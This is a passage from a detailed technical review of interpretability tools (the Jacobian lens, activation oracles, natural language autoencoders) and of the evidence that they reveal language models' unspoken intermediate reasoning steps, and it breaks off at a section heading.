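| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

The mixed-stage model did better at arithmetic without its vectors, so vectors can even hurt performance. Its training included more practice at other stages, which may have made it good at answering without them.

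A model that does well without its vectors might still use them when they are present. To test this, Aswal and colleagues also applied their graded patching measure, which inserts states from one question into a run on another. On ProsQA, restoring the vectors recovered none of the original output, while restoring the states at the question's own tokens recovered most of it. On GSM8k, restoring single vectors had small effects, but restoring all of them together had the largest effect of any intervention in Coconut and CODI.

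Aswal and colleagues also looked for the directions within each vector that most affected the model's error. Removing those directions on ProsQA did no damage, but amplifying them up to a hundredfold changed answers in Coconut and the pause-token model more often than amplifying random directions did. They take this to mean that a vector can influence the output to varying degrees, rather than being simply used or ignored. That is reasonable, but such strong amplification tests how a vector could affect the output, not how it does in normal operation.

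Li and colleagues found a similar difference between tasks. When they set a single vector to zero, answers to GSM8k problems changed about 10% to 20% of the time in several models, and sometimes more. Answers to commonsense questions mostly changed less than 10% of the time.

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) published a more favourable study the same month, *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, using models of up to 8 billion parameters, much larger than GPT-2. They trained a linear map to turn groups of vectors into the hidden states that a model has at the end of each written step. The mapped vectors pointed in much the same direction as the real states, with a cosine similarity 0.61 higher than without the map. Shifting an early vector towards a chosen answer, without changing its length, changed the model's answer in 21.5% to 24.1% of cases.

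Chang and colleagues used these findings to adjust the vectors while the model was running, without retraining it. Accuracy rose by between 0.4 and 1.8 points in all 120 comparisons, across three models, two training methods and four sets of questions. The gains are small, but such consistency would be surprising if the vectors had no effect on the answers.

There is less support for the stronger claim that the vectors faithfully encode the reasoning. Removing all the vectors changed only 10.7% of answers, so most answers did not depend on them. The nudges had twice that effect because the researchers aimed them at an answer, so they are evidence that the vectors can steer the model, but not that they normally do. A linear map trained on written steps could also succeed by picking up a problem's topic or copies of its numbers.

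Chang and colleagues also moved whole sequences of vectors from one problem to another. They describe the result as a transfer of reasoning plans. Only 2.5% of answers changed, compared with 95% when they moved written steps. The output shifted towards the other problem's answer 48.3% of the time, about as often as it would if the direction were random.

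## The Jacobian lens tested on unspoken steps

Much of the evidence on middle steps, including the numbers in CODI's vectors, comes from the logit lens, which works only where a model stores a concept in the format of its output layer. On 6 July 2026, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* announced the Jacobian lens, a tool that corrects for differences in format. The underlying research paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, mainly examines whether models have something like the "global workspace" of one theory of human consciousness, a small shared store that many separate processes can read. Its reasoning experiments use known intermediate steps, first to score the lens as a readout tool and then to test whether the model uses what the lens finds.

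### How the lens translates a hidden state

A small change to a hidden state in a middle layer changes the final-layer states at the same position and at later ones. A Jacobian is the table of these effects. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final state per unit of change in one number of the middle state. Gurnee and colleagues compute one table per layer and average it over 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long:

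J = average of ∂h(final layer, t′) / ∂h(middle layer, t), over passages and positions t′ ≥ t

To read a hidden state h, they multiply it by J and then apply the model's own output step:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

As before, W is the output layer's matrix and norm is the rescaling that comes before it. The result is a ranked list of tokens.

The logit lens uses the Jacobian lens's formula without J. For example, a toy model whose states have two numbers might store "spider" as (1, 0) in layer 10, and its later layers might turn this into (0, 1), the output layer's code for "spider". The logit lens would look up (1, 0) in the output code and return some other word, while the Jacobian lens would first use J to convert (1, 0) to (0, 1) and so return "spider".

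On any single prompt, a state's effect depends on what that prompt asks for. Averaging over unrelated passages shows what the state tends to make the model say in general, either immediately or later. This is why "spider" can top the list when the model's next word will be "8".

An older correction, the tuned lens, also translates the state before the output step, but researchers train its translation (a linear map plus a constant for each layer) to match the model's final prediction, so it predicts the output well but is bad at finding middle steps. On a two-hop question that leads through Mars to the answer "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively higher layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but only meaningless fragments below layer 58 (Gurnee and colleagues number layers as percentages of the model's depth). The tuned lens gave "red"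 from layer 38 on, so someone relying on it could easily conclude that the answer forms before the bridge entity, Mars. In roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens's advantage in predicting the output came entirely from the added constant, which is the same whatever the state contains.

*J-Space* (2026) tried a similar question on Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24. With the logit lens, "spider" became visible only after layer 26, shortly before "eight" at layer 29. This is a single prompt, but it shows the expected difference between the two lenses.

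### Scoring the lenses against the answer key

For a larger comparison, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts: two-hop facts, arithmetic with an order of operations, multilingual questions, rhyming poetry, typos and associations. Each prompt has a known intermediate that is neither in the prompt nor the model's next word. They used only single-token intermediates and chose one position per prompt to examine.

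An intermediate counts as recovered at k if it is among the lens's top k tokens at any layer. The researchers calculated the share recovered at a range of values of k and combined these shares into one score, which is 1 if a lens always ranks the intermediate first. The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-hop facts and associations but large on the other four. The tuned lens recovered almost no intermediates on associations and poetry, where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

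This scoring favors a lens whose list changes from layer to layer, because each layer is another chance to include the right word. That puts the tuned lens at a disadvantage, since it tends to repeat one prediction. The scoring also doesn't penalize wrong words. The scores therefore show that the Jacobian lens often finds an intermediate step that researchers already know to look for, but not how far to trust its top words when the intermediate is unknown. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the top words sometimes make no sense to them, but they have not measured how often.

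Results on other models suggest that the Jacobian lens's advantage is real but depends on the layer and the model. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared it with the logit lens on Minerva-7B. In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens succeeded on four prompts where the logit lens failed, and the reverse never happened. In the early layers the split was six to four, which the paper treats as noise. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) asked models to think of a sport without naming it. In one model, the Jacobian lens gave the sport a probability of 0.54 at a middle layer where the logit lens showed only bits of punctuation. In another, Huginn-0125, the logit lens already found the right word, though weakly.

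### Exchanging one concept for another

The lens also assigns each token a direction in the hidden state, the one that most directly raises that token's score. This allows a more selective intervention than overwriting a whole state. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the state lies along the directions for "spider" and "ant", and exchanged the two amounts. With V holding the two directions side by side and V⁺ its pseudoinverse (the matrix that recovers the two amounts from the state),

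c = V⁺h  and  h(new) = h + V(c(swapped) − c)

If the state contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap leaves it with 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant" and changes nothing outside those two directions. Making this swap at every token position changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6.

They repeated this on 50 two-hop prompts, replacing each intermediate with a random alternative from the same category. A swap counted as successful only if the model's top answer became the one the new intermediate implied. These swaps succeeded on 54% of prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit lens and tuned lens directions succeeded substantially less often in all three models.

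This design avoids two problems with earlier swaps. The swap takes nothing from a second prompt, so it can't bring in copied inputs or a finished answer. It also inserts only as much "ant" as there was "spider", so a model that had not formed "spider" would get almost no "ant". In *CaKE*, by contrast, Yao and colleagues may have supplied a country where the model had been answering without one. In a related experiment, the swaps failed mostly where the original concept was only weakly present.

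The 30% of swaps that failed are harder to interpret. The model may have reached those answers by a shortcut, or the lens direction may capture only part of the intermediate, leaving enough of the original to produce the old answer. The rates also come from questions the models handle well. Sonnet 4.5 answers almost all of the two-hop set correctly without any intervention, so the swaps provide little evidence about what happens when a model knows both facts and still fails.

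Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for tokens the model was likely to output next. When they did this over a wide enough range of layers, two-hop accuracy fell to nearly zero, while scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests barely changed. Accuracy on school maths problems fell much more when the model answered directly than when it wrote out its steps, as one would expect if the written steps hold some of the intermediate results.

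### Whether the intermediate already contains the answer

A successful swap has another possible explanation. Spiders are associated with the number 8, so the direction for "spider" might overlap with the direction for "8". Swapping in "ant" would then directly add part of the direction for "6", and the model would not need to look up how many legs an ant has.

To test whether the intermediate's direction worked only because it contained the answer, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves (8 for 6) and compared the layers at which the two kinds of swap worked. If it did, both should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate took effect earlier, by a median of about 17%. The comparison covers only successful swaps, and because the 17% is a median, overlap with the answer could still fully explain the effect on some prompts.

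An outside reviewer whom Anthropic asked to comment on the paper raised a subtler possibility. For the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the model might represent Paris as roughly France plus a general "capital city" component. It could then get "something French" from champagne and "capital city" from the wording, in parallel, and add them together. "France" would be readable and swapping it would change the answer, even though the model wouldn't use France to look up its capital in a second step.

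If the simpler explanation were right, swapping the intermediate (France) and swapping the answer (Paris) should work about equally well in the middle layers. In Claude, swapping the intermediate works clearly better there, so the reviewer thinks this explanation is unlikely for Anthropic's results. But the reviewer's own team repeated the test on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and found that swapping the answer worked better. The reviewer suspects that the Qwen questions were too easy and included too many closely related pairs like France and Paris. That is plausible, but the two-hop result has not yet been reproduced outside Anthropic in a way that rules out the simpler explanation.

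Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether the lens directions captured the part of the state that matters. For 90 two-hop prompts, they built a representation of each intermediate without using the lens. To represent China, for example, they averaged the states from prompts that hint at China in different ways and ask different things about it, then subtracted the average over all intermediates. They split each representation into a part that 25 lens directions could reproduce, which accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance, and a remainder. They then made the same kind of swap with each part.

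| What the researchers swapped | Prompts where the answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| The lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| The lens part of the averaged representation | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the intermediate's lens directions held at their original values | 6% |

The remainder seems to work mostly by causing later layers to write the new intermediate into the lens directions. When the researchers prevented this, most of the remainder's effect disappeared (last row).

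The comparison somewhat favours the lens, because its directions are by definition the ones with a strong average effect on what the model says. But the direction for "France" is defined by its effect on the word "France", and the swap counts as a success only if the model answers with a fact about France. A direction that only made the model more likely to say its own word would fail this test.

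### (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, layer by layer

The paper's arithmetic example has two intermediate values, 21 and 42, and Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answers 49. At the last token of the prompt, none of these three numbers appears in the lens's top ranks for about the first third of the model. They then rise together and separate around layer 71, where 21 reaches first place. The value 42 follows about eight layers later, and 49 reaches first place only in the final layers.

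The researchers confirmed this order with a form of patching that does not use the lens. To change 21 to another value, they averaged the states from many prompts where the first sum has that value, subtracted the average for prompts where it is 21, and added the difference to the state at one layer. Doing this around layer 71 changed the answer to match the new value, but doing it earlier or later had no effect. Changing 42 worked around layer 79, and changing 49 worked only in the last few layers. Later changes to 21 presumably have no effect because the model has already computed 42.

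Two different methods agree, which is good evidence for the order. The boundaries may be less sharp than they look, because the researchers recorded only 25 layers, which puts 71 and 79 two recorded layers apart.

A model could also get 49 without computing 21, by multiplying each number separately and adding 8 + 34 + 7. Swaps on Sonnet 4.5 are evidence against this explanation.

| Swap | Answer it implies | How the answer follows |
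|---|---|---|
| 42 replaced by 63 | 70 | 63 + 7 |
| 21 replaced by 63 | 133 | 63 × 2 + 7 |
| "doubled" replaced by "tripled" | 70 | 21 × 3 + 7 |

In each case, the implied answer went from a negligible probability to the model's top prediction. The first two rows best address the worry about hidden answers. The researchers inserted the same direction for 63 both times and got different answers, so that direction can't have contained the answer, and the model must have applied the remaining steps to 63.

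The third row involves an unexpected intermediate step. The researchers drew an attribution graph with lens directions as its nodes, and the node for 42 received input from the nodes for 21 and "doubled". The graph had no separate node for 2, so the model seems to combine "times" and "2" into a single operation before applying it. A researcher who had looked only for 21 and 42 would have found both and missed this step.

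The lens shows little of the first addition. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect on the answer, so the model apparently adds them in some other format and only the result appears in the lens directions. The node for 21 also includes nearby readings such as 26 and 29, which Gurnee and colleagues think are early, imprecise versions of the 21. That would fit the "sum near 92" that Lindsey and colleagues found when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, but nobody has tested whether this model combines a rough estimate with a last digit in the same way.

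The graph covers a single expression, and Gurnee and colleagues chose which part of the graph to show. Most of the influence on the output runs through nodes that can't be named using the lens.

### Readable but unused, and used but unreadable

Two other experiments in the paper distinguish more clearly than the two-hop questions between what the lens can read and what the model uses. In the first, the model sees a passage in Spanish that never names the language. "Spanish" appears in the lens about equally often whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changes the answer when the model has to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it (Victor Hugo replaces Gabriel García Márquez). When the task is to continue the passage, the model still writes fluent Spanish after the swap, so that task does not depend on the word. The results were similar across eight passages.

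The second experiment shows the opposite. Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a text with lines of even length, which requires keeping track of how many characters each line contains. It broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared at twenty positions, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the answer changed from F to S, although the model never wrote a number.

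An empty readout doesn't show that a model lacks an intermediate, even when the lens works well on other tasks. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a value enters the lens directions when the model has to report it or pass it to an operation that depends on the prompt, and stays out when a routine process handles it. They admit that they can't predict which tasks will fall into which group. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use known intermediates to check a model's reasoning.

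*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) later used the lens to look for carried digits and results in the open model Olmo 3 7B. It cautiously treats a readout alone as a description of the model's state, not as evidence that the model uses the value.

### Long words and number words

The lens has one direction per token, so it has none for an intermediate that takes several tokens. If the intermediate is "photosynthesis", the lens can at best show "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tested this limit on 126 questions whose intermediates were one to four tokens long. The lens did well on single-token intermediates and sharply worse as they got longer. All six sets in the main comparison use single-token intermediates, so their scores don't measure how well the lens handles names like Tchaikovsky.

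The researchers' partial solution is a "template" for each word. They collect passages that break off just before the word would appear, average the model's states at that point, and adjust the result to bring out what distinguishes this word from others. Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Templates worked about equally well for all lengths, but they sometimes jump ahead to the answer, like the tuned lens. (The next section covers tools that describe a state in whole sentences.)

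In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues put a concept in the prompt, as in "the capital of France is", and swapped it for another of the same kind. The swaps changed the answer as intended in 42 of 48 trials with countries, but in none of 48 with number words. They suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the lens directions, or may represent them in a form that doesn't match the directions for the number words.

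The arithmetic example somewhat supports the first explanation. Swapping the numbers the prompt supplied for the first addition had no effect, while swapping the numbers the model had computed worked. The prompt also supplied the number word in the failed trials. Whatever the reason, a failed swap of a number is weak evidence that the model doesn't use that number.

### A replication on Qwen and a failure on GPT-2

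The reviewer's team built its lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 passages. That should be enough, since Gurnee and colleagues found that their lens beat the other two with as few as ten. The team had to write new questions to suit a weaker model. It reproduced the results on multilingual questions and typos, both for reading the intermediate step and for swapping it. It also counts associations as a success, despite low scores. The result for two-hop facts was ambiguous, as described above. The team failed to reproduce the results on poetry and arithmetic, possibly because of mistakes in the set-up or because the model is less capable.

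For now, therefore, the layer-by-layer arithmetic is a finding about Anthropic's models. The reviewer still finds it particularly convincing because the intermediates appeared in distinct bands of layers and in the expected order, and considers the patching done without the lens significant further support. The reviewer expects the lens to produce many false positives and to be more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

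Another replication attempt, on two sizes of GPT-2, concluded that the Jacobian lens does not work on these models. It first compared how highly the Jacobian lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers of the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. Fitting it on 150 passages instead of 30 did not help.

This test involved no hidden intermediates. Gurnee and colleagues also found that their lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which they regard as a good sign because a lens that predicts the output tends to hide the steps before it. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites earlier results in which the logit lens fails entirely on some other models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

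The second GPT-2 measurement compared how well each lens predicted the tokens one to five places further ahead. The Jacobian lens did worse at every distance. This is more of a problem for the lens than the first measurement, because one might expect a tool built from average effects on later outputs to do better here. The result casts doubt on the rationale for the lens, at least in small models. It doesn't test whether the lens finds intermediates, because the next few words of a text are not unspoken steps either.

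The GPT-2 work also found a problem that can affect any rank-based score. With all but the largest 1% of the entries in J deleted, the lens rose to first place at 7 of 11 layers. But its top choices were the same nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces, on every prompt, and it scored well because the next token is often one of them. Tests with known intermediates are less prone to this problem, because a fixed set of guesses would rarely include the right intermediate, such as "Mars".

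A fair test on GPT-2 would need two-hop questions that the model can answer without writing out any steps. The GPT-2 that Yao, Du and colleagues trained on facts about invented people would be a good candidate, because their probes and swaps have already indicated in which layers each entity appears. If the lens works, it should find the same entities in the same layers.

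## Language models that describe activations in words

The Jacobian lens can show "21" but can't describe in a sentence what the model is doing with it. Two newer readout tools use a language model to describe hidden states, which researchers in this area usually call activations. Both can name a known intermediate in plain English, but the language model doing the reading may be able to work out the intermediate by itself.

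### Two ways to train a reader

An activation oracle answers questions about hidden states. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model under study and fine-tune it on about a million examples. A typical prompt is "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where each question mark is a placeholder for a saved state. After the copy's second layer, they add the saved state v to the placeholder's own state h, scaled to the same length:

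h(new) = h + |h| · v / |v|

More than half of the training questions ask for the words just before or after the saved states. Some others are about the model's instructions or simple properties of the text.

A natural language autoencoder needs no questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model together. One, the verbalizer, receives a single hidden state in place of a token and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the state. The researchers score the pair by the fraction of variance explained:

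FVE = 1 − (average |h − ĥ|²) / (average |h − h̄|²)

Here ĥ is the rebuilt state and h̄ is the average state. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

An untrained copy of the model produces nonsense when it receives a hidden state as a token. The researchers therefore begin by training both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a passage and guesses, from the text alone, what a model would be thinking about at the end of it. After that, training rewards only accurate reconstruction and doesn't require the descriptions to be true.

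### A reader that can do the sum itself

A linear probe can at most combine what it finds in a simple way, while an oracle or verbalizer is a complete language model, usually with the same knowledge and skills as the model under study. For example, it might read a state from the end of (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. If the state retains enough of the prompt to recover the expression, the oracle or verbalizer can calculate 21 and 42 itself and present them as the model's steps, whether or not the model computed them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this kind of inference the most worrying limitation of their method.

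A model that describes activations (the reader) may work out an intermediate step itself instead of finding it in the activations. This risk is especially high for known intermediates, because by definition anyone can compute them from the question. Filters like the one in SOCRATES don't help, since they stop the model under study from guessing the answer but don't stop the reader from working out the bridge entity. The reader can also do more computation than the model under study, because it can write hundreds of tokens, while that model had to answer immediately.

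In 2026, researchers tested an activation oracle for Qwen3-8B on about 900 competition maths problems, giving it the model's activations from the text of each problem. The oracle reliably wrote convincing solutions that ended in the right answer, apparently just as often when Qwen3-8B itself got the problem badly wrong.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that language models that describe another model's activations often report their own factual knowledge instead of the monitored model's. It also cites evidence that existing benchmarks for these models can be solved from the conversation transcript alone.

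### What a verbalizer reports about 7 × 24

In May 2026, a researcher applied Anthropic's released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B to multiplication. This autoencoder reads layer 20 of the model's 28. Qwen writes its answers one digit at a time, so the researcher had the verbalizer describe the state from which Qwen produced each digit. For 7 × 24 = 168, the descriptions contained other multiplications:

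| Digit Qwen was about to write | Multiplication in the description |
|---|---|
| 1, the first digit | 9 × 12 = 108 |
| 6, the second digit | 2 × 8 = 16 |
| 8, the third digit | 12 × 14 = 168 |

Each result has the right digit in the right place. Across all the problems, this was true in 90.5% of cases, compared with a shuffled baseline of 15%. (The baseline is above 10% because some digits are more common in products than others.)

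The results in the descriptions were rarely correct for the multiplications beside them, so the descriptions support only the digit, not the idea that Qwen solves 7 × 24 by recalling easier problems that share a digit with it. None of the three descriptions contains either of the steps a person would use, 7 × 4 = 28 and 7 × 20 = 140. The 90.5% is therefore a result about the next digit of the output, not about an intermediate step.

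The researcher also trained linear probes to predict the digit. At layer 20, the probe was right 50.8% of the time, and the correct digit was among its top three predictions 90% of the time. The researcher concluded that the verbalizer must do some of the arithmetic itself, though perhaps not much.

The gap between 50.8% and 90.5% doesn't prove this, because the state could hold the digit in a form that a linear probe can't read. The 50.8% also doesn't show that Qwen was halfway to an answer, because the probe was about as confident at layer 5, where, as in the two-step arithmetic problems, the probe was probably using copied inputs.

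### Using the model's mistakes as a check

A verbalizer could read Qwen's result from its state, or it could recover the problem and solve it independently. Both methods should produce the same digit when Qwen is right. Qwen's wrong answers can distinguish them, because a verbalizer that reads the result should give Qwen's wrong digit, while one that solves the problem correctly should give the correct digit.

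The researcher therefore used harder multiplication problems, up to three digits times three digits, and found 137 cases where Qwen wrote a wrong digit. The description contained Qwen's wrong digit in 88 of them (64%) and the correct digit in one (0.7%), compared with a shuffled baseline of about 8% for the correct digit.

This is good evidence that the verbalizer doesn't solve the problem correctly by itself, but weaker evidence that it doesn't solve the problem itself with the same mistakes as Qwen. The verbalizer began as a copy of Qwen, so it may be able to take a half-finished calculation from layer 20 and complete it much as Qwen's upper layers do, errors included. The researcher mentions that the two could make the same mistakes in parallel but doesn't think this makes the verbalizer less reliable. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict what Qwen will write, but the possibility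 matters a great deal if the aim is to find out what Qwen had computed by layer 20.

The researcher also didn't separate cases where Qwen had already written a wrong digit in the answer. The verbalizer might recover that digit from the state and continue from it, which would help it reproduce the later mistakes.

In the competition maths tests, the results were less favourable for wrong answers. The researchers applied an autoencoder to Gemma 3 27B, a larger open model from Google, just before it answered. The figures below cover the 123 easiest problems.

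| | Gemma was right (45 problems) | Gemma was wrong (78 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Description mentions Gemma's answer | 84% | 47% |
| Description singles out Gemma's answer | 42% | 0% |
| Description at least hints at steps that could lead to Gemma's answer | 76% | 14% |

A verbalizer that guesses the problem and the answer, then makes up the steps between them, would produce this pattern, because it is easier to make up steps to a right answer than to a wrong one. But an accurate verbalizer would also produce it if Gemma's wrong answers were often guesses. Even for right answers, only 16% of the descriptions looked anything like a chain of thought.

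### Editing the description

The reconstructor can help test whether the model uses the information in a description. In the multiplication test, the researcher changed every 6 in a description to a 7, had the reconstructor turn the edited text into a state, and inserted that state into Qwen. The output changed to the intended digit in only about 5% of cases. Multiplying the change by a large factor and adding it to the original state worked in a minority of cases, but usually broke the model before it produced the intended digit.

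A member of Anthropic's interpretability team replied with a patching experiment that didn't involve the autoencoder. They collected Qwen's states on many prompts of the form "For example, 7x24=168", averaged them over groups of related problems, and inserted the averages while Qwen processed other prompts. When they inserted them at layer 20, Qwen was very unlikely to write the inserted answer. The probability rose from layer 22 and had levelled off by layer 24, where the logit lens had barely begun to show the answer.

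This explains why the edits rarely worked. If layer 20 comes before Qwen settles on a digit, editing the digit there should do little, even with a perfect autoencoder. But it also makes the 90.5% harder to explain, because the descriptions contained the right digit at a layer where patching suggests that Qwen had not yet settled on one. Most likely, the state at layer 20 narrows down the possible digits and the verbalizer infers the right one.

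Editing the descriptions can work better on other tasks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet that would normally end in "rabbit". They changed references to rabbits in the description to mice and added the resulting change to the model's state. The steering succeeded about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". In another experiment, they edited descriptions so that a reward for even numbers became a penalty, and the model chose odd numbers more often than it did after a random change.

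Gemma was asked for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ − 1 and 2ⁿ + 1 are both composite. The answer is 6, but it wrote 561. The description of its activations mentioned Carmichael numbers, a special kind of composite number, and 561 is the smallest of them. When the researchers edited out this apparent mistake and steered Gemma with the difference between the original and edited descriptions, it answered 6. Such results need a comparison with unrelated edits.

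Across 65 problems of this kind, the edits corrected Gemma 11 times and edits taken from other problems corrected it 10 times, which suggests that disturbing the state was often enough to correct the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 could also guess the Carmichael mistake from the problem and the wrong answer, without seeing the description.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) warns that an edit that changes more than the claim being tested can make a description seem several times better grounded in the state than it is. Replacing every 6 with a 7, for example, may change several claims at once.

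### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

A description can be inaccurate even if the reconstructor can rebuild the state from it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the fraction of variance explained measures how well the rebuilt vector matches the original, not whether the description's claims are true. Another team tested this in summer 2026 by training autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B on deliberately false summaries. In the summary of a passage about Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the art came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

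| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after training on the summaries | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims judged true of the text after training on the summaries | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims judged true of the text at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder reconstructed states almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its claims were false. The ordinary autoencoder's claims were also inaccurate, and training it to reconstruct states made them less accurate. These percentages measure how often the claims are true of the text, because nobody has an independent record of the model's reasoning.

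Part of the explanation may be that Claude almost always quoted the end of the passage correctly, even when told to make everything false. The last token matters a lot for reconstruction. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes that token, reached 0.67. The false claims may also encode information about the text, if they vary with it in a way that the reconstructor can learn.

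For comparison, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that for Qwen3-8B, a reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, explained 0.64 of the variance.

Mentioning an intermediate value may therefore raise the score too little for training to reward it. In one problem from the competition maths set, a can of soup costs 24 cents and the task is to find how many cans a dollar buys. The researchers varied the price and checked how well three open autoencoders reconstructed the resulting states. All three did worse than using the average state across the variants. Gemma's reconstructions changed with the price, but Qwen2.5-7B's apparently did not. A description that scores 0.7 on varied text may therefore still miss the numbers in a problem.

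More training may not fix this. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B answer competition problems from the MATH dataset without writing out steps, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 whether the descriptions mentioned a plausible method. The scores rose early in training and then fell, while reconstruction kept improving. Even a high score would be weak evidence of latent reasoning, because a verbalizer could name a plausible method just by recognising the type of problem.

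Autoencoders for stronger models do better. For Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about the theme of a text were true, but only 24% of claims about specific details were. The descriptions can also lead researchers to findings that other methods support. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the model a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492, and the model reported 491. The descriptions suggested that it had computed 491 before using the calculator. An attribution graph then provided better evidence, showing that features for "ends with 91" were active on the original problem.

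### Text inversion and AObench

A reader performs text inversion when it reconstructs the words around a hidden state and uses them to answer. Activation oracles are likely to be good at this because much of their training consists of predicting nearby words.

In March 2026, researchers used an oracle for Qwen3-32B to look for text inversion. They wrote 25 pairs of problems, one complete and one with a fact missing. For example, one version gave the length and width of a swimming pool, and the other gave only its floor area. They then collected 54 neutral fragments, such as "No, because it's a", that appeared in the model's reasoning on both versions, which gave them states from different problems for identical tokens.

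The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of the 54 cases on whether information was missing, and it never identified the missing fact. This suggests that it relied on the words of the fragment. However, the model may not have represented the gap, in which case even a better reader might find no sign of it in the model's states. The test needs a positive control, such as a probe that can tell the two versions apart.

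The same researchers studied points where Qwen3-32B was about to abandon a line of reasoning and asked the oracle why. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific. When they removed cases where a language model could give the right reason from the preceding text alone, about 5% remained. So text inversion explains many of the successes, but perhaps not all.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) introduces AObench, a set of eleven tests designed to make text inversion less useful. One test again uses the same tokens from different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ. Another interrupts a model partway through its reasoning and asks which answer the model would give if it had to respond immediately. A third uses a model trained to hint at a secret word without writing it.

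AObench reduces, but does not remove, the risk that an oracle could succeed just by recovering the text. One of its tasks gives the oracle activations from an equation and asks for the numbers in it, which are already in the text. Hints about a secret word may also reveal the word.

Bauer and colleagues' improved oracle raised the average chance-adjusted score from 0.244 to 0.435. The oracles they trained on specific tasks often matched linear probes but never significantly beat them. They also briefly tried a model that received the preceding text instead of hidden states. It performed about as well as an oracle, though they don't consider this strong evidence.

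### Readers that miss what is there

Descriptions of activations sometimes miss a value that other methods can find. An early autoencoder for Qwen3-8B produced descriptions specific enough to pick out the right state from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But its descriptions of states from the end of prompts like "4 * 7 = " never gave a two-digit answer correctly. A linear probe on the same states identified the first digit of those answers every time. The probe may have worked out the digit from the inputs, but the autoencoder's verbalizer could have worked it out the same way.

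Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found a more specific failure. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without writing it. They then compared how often different oracles could name the word:

| The oracle's training states came from | Secret word named |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% |
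| A model with the same secret word | 35% |

The last oracle learned not to report the word that was present throughout its training, although one would expect it to specialize in that word. A plausible reason is that the word was never relevant to the training questions, so the oracle learned to ignore it.

The word was still detectable inside the oracle. At layer 33, a linear probe identified which of the five words was the secret far more often than chance, though it might have done this by recognising the fine-tuned model instead of the word itself. Bersia and Gaintseva got more convincing evidence by removing the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23. The probability of the secret word then rose again, which shows that the information had reached the oracle but the oracle's training had kept it out of the answer.

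If an oracle doesn't mention an intermediate result, the model may never have formed it, or the oracle may have learned not to report it.

### Tasks that would be fair to a reader

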